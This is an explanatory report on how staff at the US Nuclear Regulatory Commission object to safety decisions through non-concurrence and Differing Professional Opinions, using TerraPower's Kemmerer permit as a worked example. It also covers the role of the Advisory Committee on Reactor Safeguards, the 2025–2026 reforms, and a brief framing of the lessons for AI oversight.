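# Staff Dissent Channels and Reactor Safeguards Committee Letters at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Their Use for AI

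## How the NRC reaches a licensing decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. Congress created it in 1975 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, as the reporter Camacho recounts in *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026). Up to five commissioners ("the Commission") head the agency. Engineers, scientists and lawyers do the technical work under the Executive Director for Operations, the most senior staff official. Staff who think a safety decision is wrong can formally object through non-concurrence while the decision is still a draft, or through a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) once the agency has adopted it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts, reviews reactor applications and publishes its conclusions in letters to the Commission.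 AI developers and the governments that oversee them must now also decide how to act on technical safety arguments when experts disagree.

### One reactor, from filing to permit

The Kemmerer Power Station in Wyoming is a recent example of the whole path. TerraPower, a company with backing from Bill Gates, wants to build a reactor there that uses liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant. Under the rules it applied through, a company needs two approvals: a construction permit, which rests on a preliminary design, and later an operating license, which rests on the finished one. (A different set of rules lets an applicant ask for both together.)

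According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), TerraPower began sending in white papers and topical reports well before it applied, and the staff assessed how ready its draft application was. The company filed the application on March 28, 2024. Its core was a preliminary safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the plant, analyzes possible accidents and argues that the design would handle them. Other industries would call this a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

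On May 21, 2024, the staff accepted the application for detailed review. They checked the safety report against the regulations, asked the company to confirm particular points, and ran audits. At the same time, they reviewed 13 of TerraPower's topical reports and attached limits or conditions to the use of each. TerraPower filed a revised safety report in October 2025.

NRC staff explain in a safety evaluation why an application does or does not meet the safety requirements. Named staff and managers must sign off on the document before it is issued, a step the NRC calls concurrence. For Kemmerer, the staff reduced the amount of legal review. They asked the agency's lawyers for advice on the chapters they thought riskiest, requested a formal "no legal objection" on a few, and marked others as needing no legal review. They credit this, along with a small core team and heavy use of audits, for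 finishing early. Only an employee who helped write or review a document can file a non-concurrence on it, so using fewer reviewers probably also reduces the number of people who have the right to object before the decision is final.

The ACRS began its review before the staff had completed the evaluation. TerraPower and the staff presented to one of its subcommittees over five days in October 2025. The full committee met on November 5 and issued its letter on November 16. The members concentrated on what was new in the design: how the plant controls and removes heat, how it contains radioactive material, and whether the overall safety case was adequate. They supported the permit and listed matters that will need close attention before the plant can run, including sodium fires, validation of the passive cooling system and the size of the safety margins.

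The staff issued the final evaluation on December 1, 2025. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*, this was about eight months ahead of schedule for a review planned to take 27 months. The last step was a hearing before the commissioners, which the Atomic Energy Act requires for every application to build a power reactor, even if, as in this case, nobody petitions to contest it. The commissioners used a staff paper as the main testimony, sent nine written questions to the staff and the company, and authorized the permit on March 4, 2026. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* explains that they checked whether the record was adequate and whether the staff's findings were "reasonably supported in logic and fact", rather than reviewing the application afresh. They would not second-guess a technical finding unless the staff's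 review was incomplete or the record did not sufficiently explain the finding.

The NRC has since dropped that final check. In April 2026, its rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removed the environmental findings that the presiding officer had to make at such a hearing. Under a policy statement issued in June (NRC, 2026), the hearing now takes place early in the review, the public can take part, and the hearing is no longer used to confirm that the staff's work is adequate. The Commission had concluded that a formal confirmation was no longer needed and delegated the hearing, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The agency scheduled the first hearing of the new kind, on a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, for August 13, 2026, with a staff presentation and up to three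 hours of public comment.

How much the NRC gave up is arguable. In the Kemmerer case, the nine questions led to clarifications but did not change the staff's recommendation. Still, five people outside the review read the record before the permit was issued, and they could have asked about any disagreement they found in it. For an uncontested application, concurrence and the ACRS letter are now the main checks on the staff's reasoning before a permit is issued.

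### Reasonable assurance of adequate protection

Before a reactor can operate, the Commission must find "reasonable assurance" that running it will not endanger public health and safety. The standard is usually shortened to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Adequate protection is a level of safety that allows some risk, and reasonable assurance is how confident the Commission must be, short of proof, that the reactor meets that level. The Atomic Energy Act does not set a number for either.

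NRC regulations provide much of the detail, such as radiation dose limits and design requirements, but they are less detailed for unfamiliar reactors. Kemmerer's construction permit is the first in over 50 years, under that set of rules, for a commercial power reactor not cooled by ordinary water. TerraPower wrote its own principal design criteria to replace the general ones in the regulations.

At the construction stage, the commissioners also have to find that the applicant has a research program reasonably designed to settle the open safety questions, and that there is reasonable assurance the program will settle them by the date construction ends. For Kemmerer, that date is February 28, 2031.

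One of those open questions shows how competent people can disagree under this standard. In the Kemmerer design, liquid sodium carries heat from the reactor to heat exchangers, where it warms molten salt. The NRC order lists a possible reaction between the sodium and the salt there among the greatest uncertainties about hazards at the plant. The company intends either to design the exchangers so that a reaction cannot happen, or to show that any credible failure would bring only negligible amounts of the two together. It needs more research to do either. The staff proposed a permit condition requiring the company to report on that research every year, and the commissioners accepted it. An engineer could agree with the staff on every fact about sodium and salt and still think the research should come before construction, because the legal standard leaves to judgment how much has to be known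 and by when.

Specialists can also disagree about probabilities. TerraPower is the first applicant for a power reactor to rest its whole case on a risk-based method. Its designers work out accident scenarios across a range of likelihoods, test how the plant's equipment responds to each, and use the results to refine the design and decide which equipment is safety-critical. The ACRS expected that some of those classifications might change as the risk assessment develops. Nobody has yet operated the design, so there is little data to settle disagreements over how likely a failure is.

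### Where a member of staff can object

The NRC lets its staff disagree at several points in this process. NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, a staff poster, lists four internal channels for doing so. The ACRS letter should be considered alongside them, although it is the committee's own advice and employees cannot file one.

| Channel | Who may use it | At what stage |
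|---|---|---|
| Informal discussion | Any employee or contractor | Any time; the NRC expects people to start here |
| Open Door Policy | Any employee | Any time, with any manager up to the Chairman |
| Non-concurrence | An employee who helped write or review the document | While the document is a draft in concurrence |
| Differing Professional Opinion | Any employee or contractor | After the NRC has adopted the position |
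| ACRS letter | The committee's members | After their review, before the licensing decision |

The Open Door Policy is the least structured of the formal channels. NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015), a management directive, lets an employee take any work-related concern to any supervisor, manager or commissioner without clearing it with the managers in between. The concern can be technical or personal, spoken or written. The employee does not have to use the policy before filing a non-concurrence or a DPO, and can use it while either is in progress. The manager should listen, answer questions, help where practical and point out the other channels, but does not have to issue a formal ruling. A manager will normally keep the employee's name confidential on request, unless the concern makes no sense without the name, someone needs it to judge how reliable the information is, or a law or policy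 requires disclosure.

A commissioner may have to decline to discuss a concern that relates to a proceeding in which the Commission acts as judge, so an employee may be unable to raise it with commissioners when a contested application is close to decision. The same directive lets an employee take a safety issue straight to the chairman or any member of the ACRS, and the committee may invite the employee to appear before it. The issue then also goes to the NRC office director or regional administrator responsible for the subject, who may be the manager whose position the employee disputes.

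The directive forbids reprisal, which it defines to include harassment, intimidation, disciplinary action and discrimination. It also defines a "chilling effect", which exists when an event or decision leads staff to believe that managers suppress or discourage concerns, or will punish people for raising them. A chilling effect can therefore exist even if nobody has suffered a reprisal.

### Routes outside the staff

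People can also raise safety objections with officials who don't write the safety evaluation, and most who do so are outsiders. The most formal way is a contested hearing. A person or group can petition to intervene if a reactor may affect their interests. The petition sets out specific disputed issues, which the NRC calls contentions. A panel of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board decides whether the petitioner has standing and which contentions to admit. For Long Mott, a plant that a Dow subsidiary plans to build in Texas, the board admitted two contentions from a local group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper. The NRC commissioners dismissed the company's appeal of that ruling as moot in August 2026.

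These hearings used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review. Under a rule the NRC finalized in October 2026, they start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention and run alongside the review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), which draws on the agency's announcement, gives a target of about a year for resolving most cases. An intervenor may therefore have to begin arguing before the staff publish their final reasoning.

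Anyone may also petition the NRC to change a rule or to act against a license holder. The NRC's Inspector General, who works independently of the agency's management, investigates misconduct. An employee who suffers reprisal can complain to the Inspector General, to the US Office of Special Counsel, or to the Department of Labor within 180 days. These offices deal with how managers treated the employee, so a ruling in the employee's favor would not settle the underlying safety question. Congress can ask about both the treatment and the safety question. In September 2025, the NRC's then chairman, David Wright, told a Senate committee that an Energy Department official had spoken of the NRC "rubber-stamping" reactors that other departments had already tested. Wright testified that he had rejected the idea. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had mischaracterized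 the remark.

### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on May 23, 2025. In it, he argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly considering the drawbacks of that caution for the country. The order makes facilitating nuclear power part of the agency's mission, alongside safety. It also requires a reorganization and staff cuts, but allows some functions, such as new reactor licensing, to grow.

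The order sets a maximum of 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year for a decision on keeping an existing reactor running. The clock stops only if the applicant is at fault, and caps on the fees the NRC may charge by the hour are meant to enforce the limits. The Kemmerer review, which the NRC presented as fast, took just over 23 months from filing to a permit that covered only construction. Time that staff spend working through an objection counts toward the 18 months.

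Trump also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18. The new rules are to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. That matters for a plant like Kemmerer, where the staff and the ACRS both left hard questions for the operating license. If a reviewer's doubt proves right only after construction has started, the NRC may find it harder to act on.

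The 18-month deadline passed on November 23, 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC had finalized its first major change to the reactor regulations under the order only a month earlier. The broad overhaul of reactor licensing was still a proposal in September. A separate order from February 2025 also requires draft rules to go through White House review. If the NRC and the reviewers cannot agree on a draft, the president decides.

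The order requires the ACRS's personnel and functions to be cut to the minimum needed for its statutory duties, and it limits the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule to carry this out. One change would end mandatory committee review of license renewals for existing reactors, according to the investment writer Gayed (2026) in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*. Comments close on December 17, and the rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections.

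## How a staff objection is filed, reviewed and decided

Suppose an engineer on the Kemmerer review had believed that TerraPower should finish its research on sodium and salt before it started building. Until the staff issued the safety evaluation on December 1, 2025, the engineer could have filed a non-concurrence, which managers would have had to consider before issuing the document. After that date, the engineer could have filed a differing professional opinion (DPO). A small panel of NRC experts from outside the review would have studied it and advised a senior manager, who would have decided it.

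Management directives, the NRC's internal rulebooks, set out the detailed rules for both processes. The agency approved the directive on non-concurrence in November 2020 and the one on DPOs in July 2023. On March 6, 2026, it revised both processes, mainly to make them faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), which draws on an interview with Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, describes much shorter time goals and a new method of ranking objections by safety significance. It reports no change to who may file, sit on a panel or make the decision, so the two directives are still the best guide on those points.

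### How the processes developed

Both processes are older than these rules. The NRC had a DPO process with an appeal stage by 2009 at the latest. *DPO-2008-001* (2010) is the NRC's published file on an objection to how the agency was closing a generic safety issue (one that affects many reactors), and it includes a manager's statement of views for the appeal. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Non-Concurrence Process* described non-concurrence as an agencywide process managed by the Office of Enforcement. That office still runs both processes. According to the NRC, the branch in charge also works on protecting employees at licensed companies and on the agency's own safety culture program.

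The agency has revised the rules every few years. In a March 2014 version of the non-concurrence directive, it already told managers to consider an objection's safety significance, urgency and complexity when deciding how to handle it (NRC 2014). In a November 2014 blog post on improvements to the DPO process, the agency wrote that its employees should feel as free to speak up as it expects workers at nuclear companies to feel (NRC 2014). Under the August 2015 DPO directive, employees could challenge management decisions and established practices as well as technical positions (NRC 2015).

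The current directives grew out of an internal study of reprisal and the chilling effect and an Office of Enforcement project to find improvements to both processes, both from 2018. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) presented the project's results that November. The new directives introduced a quick, informal settlement stage, which the NRC calls rapid resolution, and changed who may decide each kind of objection.

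### Objecting to a draft

The NRC's directive on non-concurrence (NRC, 2020) opens the process to employees who wrote the document, are on its sign-off list, or were assigned to contribute content or review it. They can use the process only once managers have formally circulated the document for sign-off. Before then, they can only discuss their disagreement informally. The process covers both technical and administrative documents, but not decisions about individual staff, matters for union bargaining or allegations of misconduct. Contractors, commissioners and ACRS members cannot use it. A lawyer representing the agency in a case cannot use it for documents about the matters in dispute.

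Other employees can ask a manager for permission to file if they have specific information that would improve the decision. The official who will sign the document can also invite someone to file if handling the objection before the decision looks more efficient than handling it afterward. Management can decline to do either, so an engineer who noticed a flaw in the Kemmerer evaluation without having worked on it might have had to wait for the final document and file a DPO.

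Employees must talk to their supervisor before filing an objection, except in extenuating circumstances. The NRC expects these conversations to settle most disagreements.

An employee on the sign-off list also has the right not to concur without filing anything, and can ask to come off the list. The NRC then deletes that person's signature block from the official copy, so later readers can't tell from the signature blocks that a reviewer dropped out. The supervisor must tell the signer and the other reviewers about the disagreement before the document goes out, but nobody has to answer it in writing. Managers may not take someone off the list to stop them from filing a non-concurrence.

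An employee who decides to file an objection should immediately tell the supervisor and the signer, and then normally has five business days to submit a form. The employee explains the objection in Section A, where the NRC asks for clear and succinct reasons and warns against anything that could seem derogatory or unprofessional. The immediate supervisor can add comments in Section B, and management records its evaluation and the outcome in Section C. On an earlier version of the form, employees could choose whether to request a written evaluation, and the supervisor had to send the objection to everyone else on the sign-off list either way. Under the 2020 directive, everyone who reviews the package is also supposed to read the form, so colleagues who have not yet signed can take the objection into account.

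The program manager, who oversees both processes from the Office of Enforcement, may first try rapid resolution. This usually means a meeting between the employee and the decision-maker, sometimes with lawyers or other technical staff. If they agree on a way forward and the employee withdraws the objection, the case closes. Otherwise, it continues through the formal process, in which a coordinator gathers input from the managers and staff involved and an "approver" reviews the result.

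In 2020 the NRC changed who serves as approver, one of its main changes that year. On the earlier form, the approver was normally the person who would sign the document, unless that person was too junior or was the employee's own supervisor. The approver is now the senior executive above the signer. Nobody on the staff outranks the Executive Director for Operations, so when the Executive Director is going to sign a document, the approver is typically the head of an office, who works for the Executive Director.

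The manager reads the non-concurrence form and either signs the document or sends it back for more work. The manager can sign even if the employee still objects. Filing can delay the document, because the NRC must complete the required steps before issuing it, although the directive also has a procedure for signing before the case formally closes. The 2020 directive set no fixed time limit. Managers worked to the document's due date and were to move it if they needed longer to consider the objection. They were also told not to hold the employee, or anyone else involved, accountable for a delay.

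If the changes satisfy the employee, they can sign off, and the official copy does not show that they objected. If they still disagree, the document shows their non-concurrence in the same way it would show a concurrence. The signer and the approver decide whether the text should also mention the non-concurrence. When a document goes to the commissioners, the completed form must go with it.

An employee with an open non-concurrence can also discuss it in detail at an ACRS meeting, including a public one, after coordinating with management. Managers are expected to tell the committee that the view is held by individual staff members and that management has not made a final decision on it. If the engineer's non-concurrence had been open when the full committee met on Kemmerer on November 5, 2025, the members could have heard both sides before writing their letter.

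### Objecting to a decision

A DPO can challenge any established technical, legal or policy position related to the NRC's mission. Under the agency's DPO directive, a position is established once it appears in a signed and dated official record, such as a letter or memorandum (NRC 2023). Contractors can use the process only for matters connected with their work for the agency. Someone whose non-concurrence failed may raise the same concern as a DPO once the document has been issued.

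The agency can turn away an objection that the DPO process has already dealt with, unless there is significant new information. It can also turn away an issue that the Commission is reviewing. The second rule might have blocked a DPO on Kemmerer between December 2025 and March 2026, while the permit was before the commissioners, but the directive is not entirely clear on this. The form includes a question about whether the objection bears directly on a decision pending before the Commission, and the program manager must alert the commissioners if it seems to. These steps would make little sense if every such objection were inadmissible.

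The form requires the employee to summarize the NRC's position, identify the document that contains it, and explain how their own view differs. They must also describe the safety or security significance of the issue, assess what would happen if the agency did not adopt their view, and propose alternatives. They rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. They list whom they have already talked to about it and roughly when, or state that special circumstances prevented this. They name the kinds of expertise a reviewer would need and say whether they want management to consider publishing the file. They can also suggest panel members in order of preference. Employees may do this work during working hours, but must agree on the amount of time with their immediate supervisor.

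An employee who wants to stay unidentified can give an unsigned DPO to a manager, or to the program manager, who agrees to file it as a surrogate. The surrogate passes questions and answers between the employee and everyone else. The surrogate has to know who the employee is, because the NRC does not accept anonymous DPOs and refers them to its investigators or to the program that handles outside allegations. The NRC warns that the surrogate may not always be able to keep the employee's identity secret, and that the records can be requested under the Freedom of Information Act. In a small technical field, colleagues may also recognize the argument.

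The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen each DPO to see whether it qualifies and which office should decide it. They can consult a "Tiger Team" drawn from a list of experts across the agency. The team can advise on whether the issue has been raised before, how serious and complex it is, and who should be on the panel. The program manager may then try rapid resolution, as in a non-concurrence. A decision-maker who fully agrees with the employee can skip the panel.

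Managers are supposed to act at once on a DPO that appears to raise an immediate danger to the public. The directive does not otherwise provide for suspending the disputed position during the review. The employee must keep carrying out tasks that follow from the final decision, even if they still think it is wrong.

### The panel and the summary of issues

The panel normally has three members, one of whom should come from the employee's list, if there is one. The program manager, the director of Enforcement, the decision-maker and the employee all help set up the panel. Its chair must be a senior executive or senior technical adviser, normally from an office other than the one responsible for the decision. The chair cannot be the employee's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. No member should have authority over the employee, and, "to the extent possible", none should have helped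 form the position in dispute. The Executive Director for Operations can approve exceptions to these rules.

A panel member the employee suggested is more likely to understand the objection and to notice if the other two members have misread it. That member could also be too sympathetic, but is only one of three.

The panel meets the employee and writes a short summary of the issues, which it sends back for comment and agreement. If the employee doesn't respond within ten business days, the panel can proceed using the original filing. The agreed summary sets the limits of the review. In the Kemmerer example, the summary would have to make clear whether the engineer was disputing how likely sodium and salt were to react, or whether the company should have to settle that question before building. A panel could agree with the staff about the first and with the engineer about the second, so a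 vague summary could lead the panel to answer the wrong question.

Fixing the scope early protects the employee from that kind of drift, but it makes the review less flexible. If the panel or the employee finds a related problem during the review, the director of Enforcement and the decision-maker must both approve adding it. If they don't approve, the employee can discuss the problem informally or file a new DPO. The panel can also describe wider problems in a separate memo to the responsible office.

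The members then examine records and interview whomever they need to. They may ask other NRC offices for help, consult the ACRS, or bring in outside experts, such as staff from the national laboratories. They are not supposed to consider the employee's qualifications or possible motives. Their report must be detailed enough for an independent reader to follow the reasoning, and both the employee and the decision-maker receive a copy.

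### The decision and the appeal

The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, but since 2023 has been able to delegate it to a deputy. The decision-maker reads the panel's report, can consult others, and can ask the panel for an addendum if the report is unclear or incomplete. A meeting with the employee beforehand is optional. The decision-maker then sends the employee a memo with the outcome, the reasons and any follow-up work. The manager in charge of that work must set completion dates and keep the employee informed.

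Until March 2026, the NRC aimed to finish a DPO within 135 business days, or about six and a half months. This was the sum of the goals for each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | Goal in the 2023 directive (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Program manager and director of Enforcement | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | Program manager, the employee and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Setting up the panel | Program manager, director of Enforcement, decision-maker and the employee | 10 |
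| Review and report | The panel | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy | 30 |
| Total | | 135 |

These were goals, and the director of Enforcement could extend the total time. The NRC warned in the directive against putting the schedule ahead of a case's safety significance and complexity, and allowed cases to move faster or slower when needed. Screening and rapid resolution could also overlap.

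An employee who disagrees with the decision has 15 business days to appeal, but contractors cannot appeal. The appeal has to identify technical flaws in the decision and stay within the agreed summary of issues. The Executive Director for Operations decides the appeal, except for offices that report directly to the Commission, where the commissioners decide. The original decision-maker writes a statement of views on the contested points. Whoever hears the appeal can conduct the review as they see fit and does not have to set up a new panel. Their decision is final within the agency.

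The 2023 goal for an appeal was 77 business days: 5 for screening, 10 for the statement of views and 60 for the decision, leaving 2 for the steps in between. A case that took the full time at every stage, including the 15 days to file the appeal, would have lasted 227 business days, or about ten and a half months.

### Should the disputed office decide?

The panel's advice is not binding, so the office head can reject an objection even if the panel unanimously agrees with the employee. The office head is normally responsible for the disputed position, and is therefore in effect judging their own office's work.

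There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. An office head must carry out the NRC's decision and answer for the result, whereas a panel disbands after it reports. The panel also considers only the questions in the agreed summary. A manager may know of something outside it, such as a related review that will settle the matter or a side effect of the proposed change on other plants. If three colleagues could overrule an office head, it would be harder to tell who was responsible for the agency's position. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, has called for clearer accountability and more centralized decision-making in this area, and for more ways to settle DPOs without escalating them.

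As a safeguard, the employee receives the panel's report, so an office head cannot reject a finding without the employee knowing. The office head must also give reasons in writing, and the employee can use the report to challenge them on appeal.

But the office head may have personally approved the disputed position, and a company may already have acted on it. Accepting the objection could mean admitting a mistake in public and reopening finished work. The NRC tries to keep people who helped form the position off the panel, evidently because it thinks such involvement can distort judgment, but it has no similar rule for the office head who decides the case. The office head also helps set up the panel, approves new issues, can ask for addenda and, at the end, decides which parts of the file the public may see. An appeal goes to the office head's boss, who relies partly on the office head's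 statement of views.

The NRC has dealt with this problem differently in its two processes. For non-concurrences, it moved approval up to the manager above the signer in 2020. For DPOs, it has allowed a deputy to decide in place of the office head since 2023. A deputy may have been less involved in the original position and may have more time, but upholding a DPO still means telling the office head that the office was wrong.

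The case for keeping the panel advisory seems stronger than the case for leaving the decision with the office whose position is disputed. The NRC could keep the panel advisory and give the decision to the head of a different office, who would still be a senior official accountable for the outcome. That official would know less about the subject, would probably take longer, and might order changes that someone else had to make. But the panel exists to supply the technical knowledge, and its chair already normally comes from another office for independence.

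### What the public can see

The NRC does not publish every objection. When a DPO closes, the program manager assembles a case file with at least the original filing, the memo that set up the panel, the panel's report and the decision. If there was an appeal, the file also includes the appeal, the statement of views and the final ruling. The employee says whether they would like management to consider releasing the file, and can ask the agency to remove their name. Management then decides whether to release it, and the DPO decision-maker has the final say over which portions, after consulting the agency's lawyers where necessary. In 2023, the goal was to complete this review in ten business days.

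The NRC posts closed files, public or not, on an internal website for its staff, though it can restrict access to sensitive ones. It keeps the files for 30 years and summarizes public cases in a weekly information report. If the agency seeks comment in the Federal Register on a document that is the subject of a public DPO, the notice must refer to the DPO file. If an objection is relevant to a contested hearing, the decision-maker and the agency's lawyers decide whether to notify the licensing board.

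The process for releasing a non-concurrence is much the same. The employee can ask for its release, and management decides. The agency's lawyers must also agree if the form contains legal advice or otherwise involves NRC attorneys. The NRC says in its cover note for published forms that the sections by the employee and the supervisor are personal opinion, and that only Section C gives the agency's official account of the facts and the reasons for its decision.

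Under these rules, the public is least likely to hear about the objections that succeed fastest. If rapid resolution works, the employee withdraws the DPO, and its file stays internal and is not posted even on the staff website. If a reviewer files a non-concurrence, wins a change and then signs off, the official copy does not record the non-concurrence. Anyone who judges the two processes only from published files will probably underestimate how often objections lead to quick corrections.

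Anyone can request unpublished files under the Freedom of Information Act, and members of Congress can ask for them directly. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter of September 18, 2026, in which Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, for every non-concurrence and DPO about the agency's work under Executive Order 14300, with management's response to each. That work then covered 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They also asked for the related ACRS letters and the commissioners' vote sheets, and requested an answer within 15 days. Together, these records would show how far each disagreement had gone within the agency.

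### The revision of March 2026

Before Trump signed his order, Congress had directed the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to look at updating the DPO process so that any effect on decisions and schedules was "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". King gave a similar reason for the revision, telling Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve objections and that many of them were not very significant for safety.

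The largest change is to the time goals. The NRC now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, depending on how significant the issue is. Non-concurrences historically took 59 business days, and their schedule followed the document's due date rather than a numerical target. For a DPO, the new goal is 11 to 21 business days, down from 135. The agency did not always meet the old DPO target, so the cut in actual working time would be larger than the difference between the two targets.

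The NRC also introduced a screening tool that ranks each new objection by safety significance and helps determine how much effort to spend on it. Under the 2023 directive, the employee already rated the significance of a DPO, and the Tiger Team could offer its own opinion. The new tool gives the agency's ranking a more formal role in both processes. It makes sense to spend less time on an objection that would matter little even if it were right, but people often disagree about how much a problem matters. A manager who thinks sodium and salt are very unlikely to meet would rank the Kemmerer engineer's objection low, even though the engineer disputes that very belief. It therefore matters a lot who applies the tool and whether the employee can contest the result, but Nuclear News doesn't report either.

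Before starting a review, the agency will now check whether it has already dealt with the same issue. For DPOs, this mostly tightens the existing rule against repeats. The change in staffing may matter more. People used to work on an objection on top of their normal jobs, which caused significant delays, according to Nuclear News. They will now work only on the objection until they finish. Since staff use the formal processes about ten times a year at most, this should not tie up many people.

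A faster decision could help the person objecting. If the Kemmerer engineer had filed a DPO on December 1, 2025, and the program manager had accepted it, a decision under the old goal would have come in about mid-June 2026, more than three months after the commissioners authorized the permit. Under the new goal, it would have come by early January, in time for the commissioners to consider it.

The old procedure seems hard to fit into 21 business days. The panel alone used to have 75, and the decision-maker had 30 to read its report and respond. An employee who took the ten days the panel used to allow for comments on the summary of issues would use almost half the new total. Full-time staff can remove the waiting between steps, but they cannot do much to shorten a difficult calculation or an outside laboratory's analysis. For hard cases, the NRC will probably have to use smaller panels,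 investigate less or miss the goal. King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

The NRC piloted the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, about 87 percent less than the historical figure. Two cases are too few to show how the process would handle a complicated dispute. Nuclear News reports no pilot for DPOs, which have the largest cut in time, and no new goal for appeals.

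## What staff objections have changed

The NRC has published some figures on how often its staff object, fewer on how long managers take to answer, and almost none on how often an objection changes the result. An objection can succeed in part. Someone with authority may read it and talk to the employee who wrote it, and managers may answer it on its technical merits. They may also change the decision, the reasons on record, or the rules for future cases because of it. Managers can still reject an objection, sometimes rightly, after hearing it fairly and answering it carefully.

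### Filings, delays and outcomes

The NRC revised the DPO program in May 2004 and put it under the Office of Enforcement. An NRC assessment (2006) covers the next 20 months, and a November 2014 NRC blog post gives totals for the first ten years. In 2006, a single agencywide non-concurrence process replaced procedures that varied by office (NRC blog post, June 2014).

The case numbers on published non-concurrence forms give a rough idea of the yearly total. If the agency numbers cases in order each year, a form marked case 15 of 2013 means staff filed at least 15 that year. The charts on the NRC staff poster also give an upper limit, because they go no higher than 25 non-concurrences and 10 DPOs in a year.

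| Period | Objections |
|---|---|
| May 2004 to December 2005 | 9 DPOs accepted, of which 2 closed, 1 withdrawn and 6 still open |
| 2004 to November 2014 | 28 DPOs filed, of which 24 decided and 1 withdrawn |
| 2013 | At least 15 non-concurrences |
| January to September 2017 | At least 12 non-concurrences and 2 DPOs |
| As King described it in March 2026 | About 10 a year or fewer, both processes together |

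NRC staff seem to object formally less often than they did a decade ago, though the reason isn't clear from the numbers. Formal objections have always been rare. The NRC makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year, so ten objections would involve fewer than 1% of them.

Slow answers are an old complaint. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General examined seven offices and found that only one had met the suggested milestones for "differing professional views", an older companion process to the DPO. The 2008 objection to how the agency was closing a generic safety issue is one example of a slow answer. According to the file list in NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010), the employee filed on October 6, 2008. The office head set up a panel on November 4, received its report on March 19, 2009, and made a decision on May 27, nearly eight months after the filing. The employee appealed in June,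 and the Executive Director for Operations decided the appeal on November 20. The panel's work alone took more than four times the 21 business days that the agency now allows for an entire DPO.

There is little evidence about what staff objections have changed. The NRC did not say how many of the 24 DPOs decided by 2014 it had accepted in full, in part or not at all. When Harrison collected complaints about both processes in 2018, data from the agency's tracking systems confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the others. Harrison recommended that the NRC track which objections "made a positive difference", which suggests that it wasn't doing so. Nuke Power Talk (2014), a blog about nuclear policy, gave an observer's impression that non-concurrences had led to changes of direction, but that in many cases the original decision stood.

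In 2014, the agency surveyed the 12 people who had filed DPOs and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said the panel was knowledgeable and independent, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey excluded former employees who had filed DPOs, and they may have been less satisfied. The agency's 2014 assessment of non-concurrence was more mixed. Employees saw the process as a way to be heard and get a response, but some who had used it felt that the final decisions did not reflect their views.

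### What would count as success

In the 2018 improvement project, Harrison refused to treat a rise in filings as a sign that staff trust the process, or a fall as a sign that managers are making better decisions, because the counts can go up or down for good or bad reasons. Staff might file less because they settle more disagreements in conversation, for example, or because they have decided that filing is pointless. The NRC cannot count the disagreements that people settle informally, so it has nothing to compare the formal ones with.

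Yearly totals also don't show who is filing or about what. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014*, one NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California submitted several non-concurrences, disagreeing with the agency's conclusion that the plant was suitably prepared for an earthquake. Repeated filings like these could come from someone with several separate objections or from someone with one objection that managers had never answered convincingly, and in either case the total would make the process look active and healthy.

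Harrison instead reasoned that the two processes exist to improve the agency's decisions, so they are effective to the degree that they do. Discussions with senior managers led to two objectives, which were to help inform decisions and to give staff a formal way to raise their views and have them addressed. An agency could achieve the second without the first if it responded to every objection but never changed a decision. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the processes even in that case, because it values giving staff a formal response.

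To explain the first objective, Harrison defined a "viable" differing view as one that, under the right conditions, would substantially change a coming decision, an existing position or the basis for either. A viable view helps the agency only if the employee raises it and the process then reaches an appropriate decision. Harrison thought that when the agency wrongly rejects sound objections, other employees become less likely to file theirs because they expect a bad decision.

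Harrison preferred to measure how well the participants in each case had lived up to the NRC's stated values and leadership model, rather than count filings. This has some merit, because if managers treat one objector badly, others will hear about it, and the next person with a viable view may never raise it. But it measures only conduct. The managers in the Kemmerer example could have been patient and respectful with the engineer and still misjudged how sodium and salt would react.

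The recommendation to track which objections made a difference is closer to what the definition requires. For each closed case, the NRC could record whether managers changed the decision, its stated basis or the agency's guidance, and whether they finished the promised follow-up work. It could also check some years later what inspections, experiments or operating experience had shown. This later check matters because a high rate of change isn't good in itself. If managers accepted every objection, either the original decisions were very poor or the managers were giving in too easily. The office whose decision was in dispute should probably not judge whether the objection helped.

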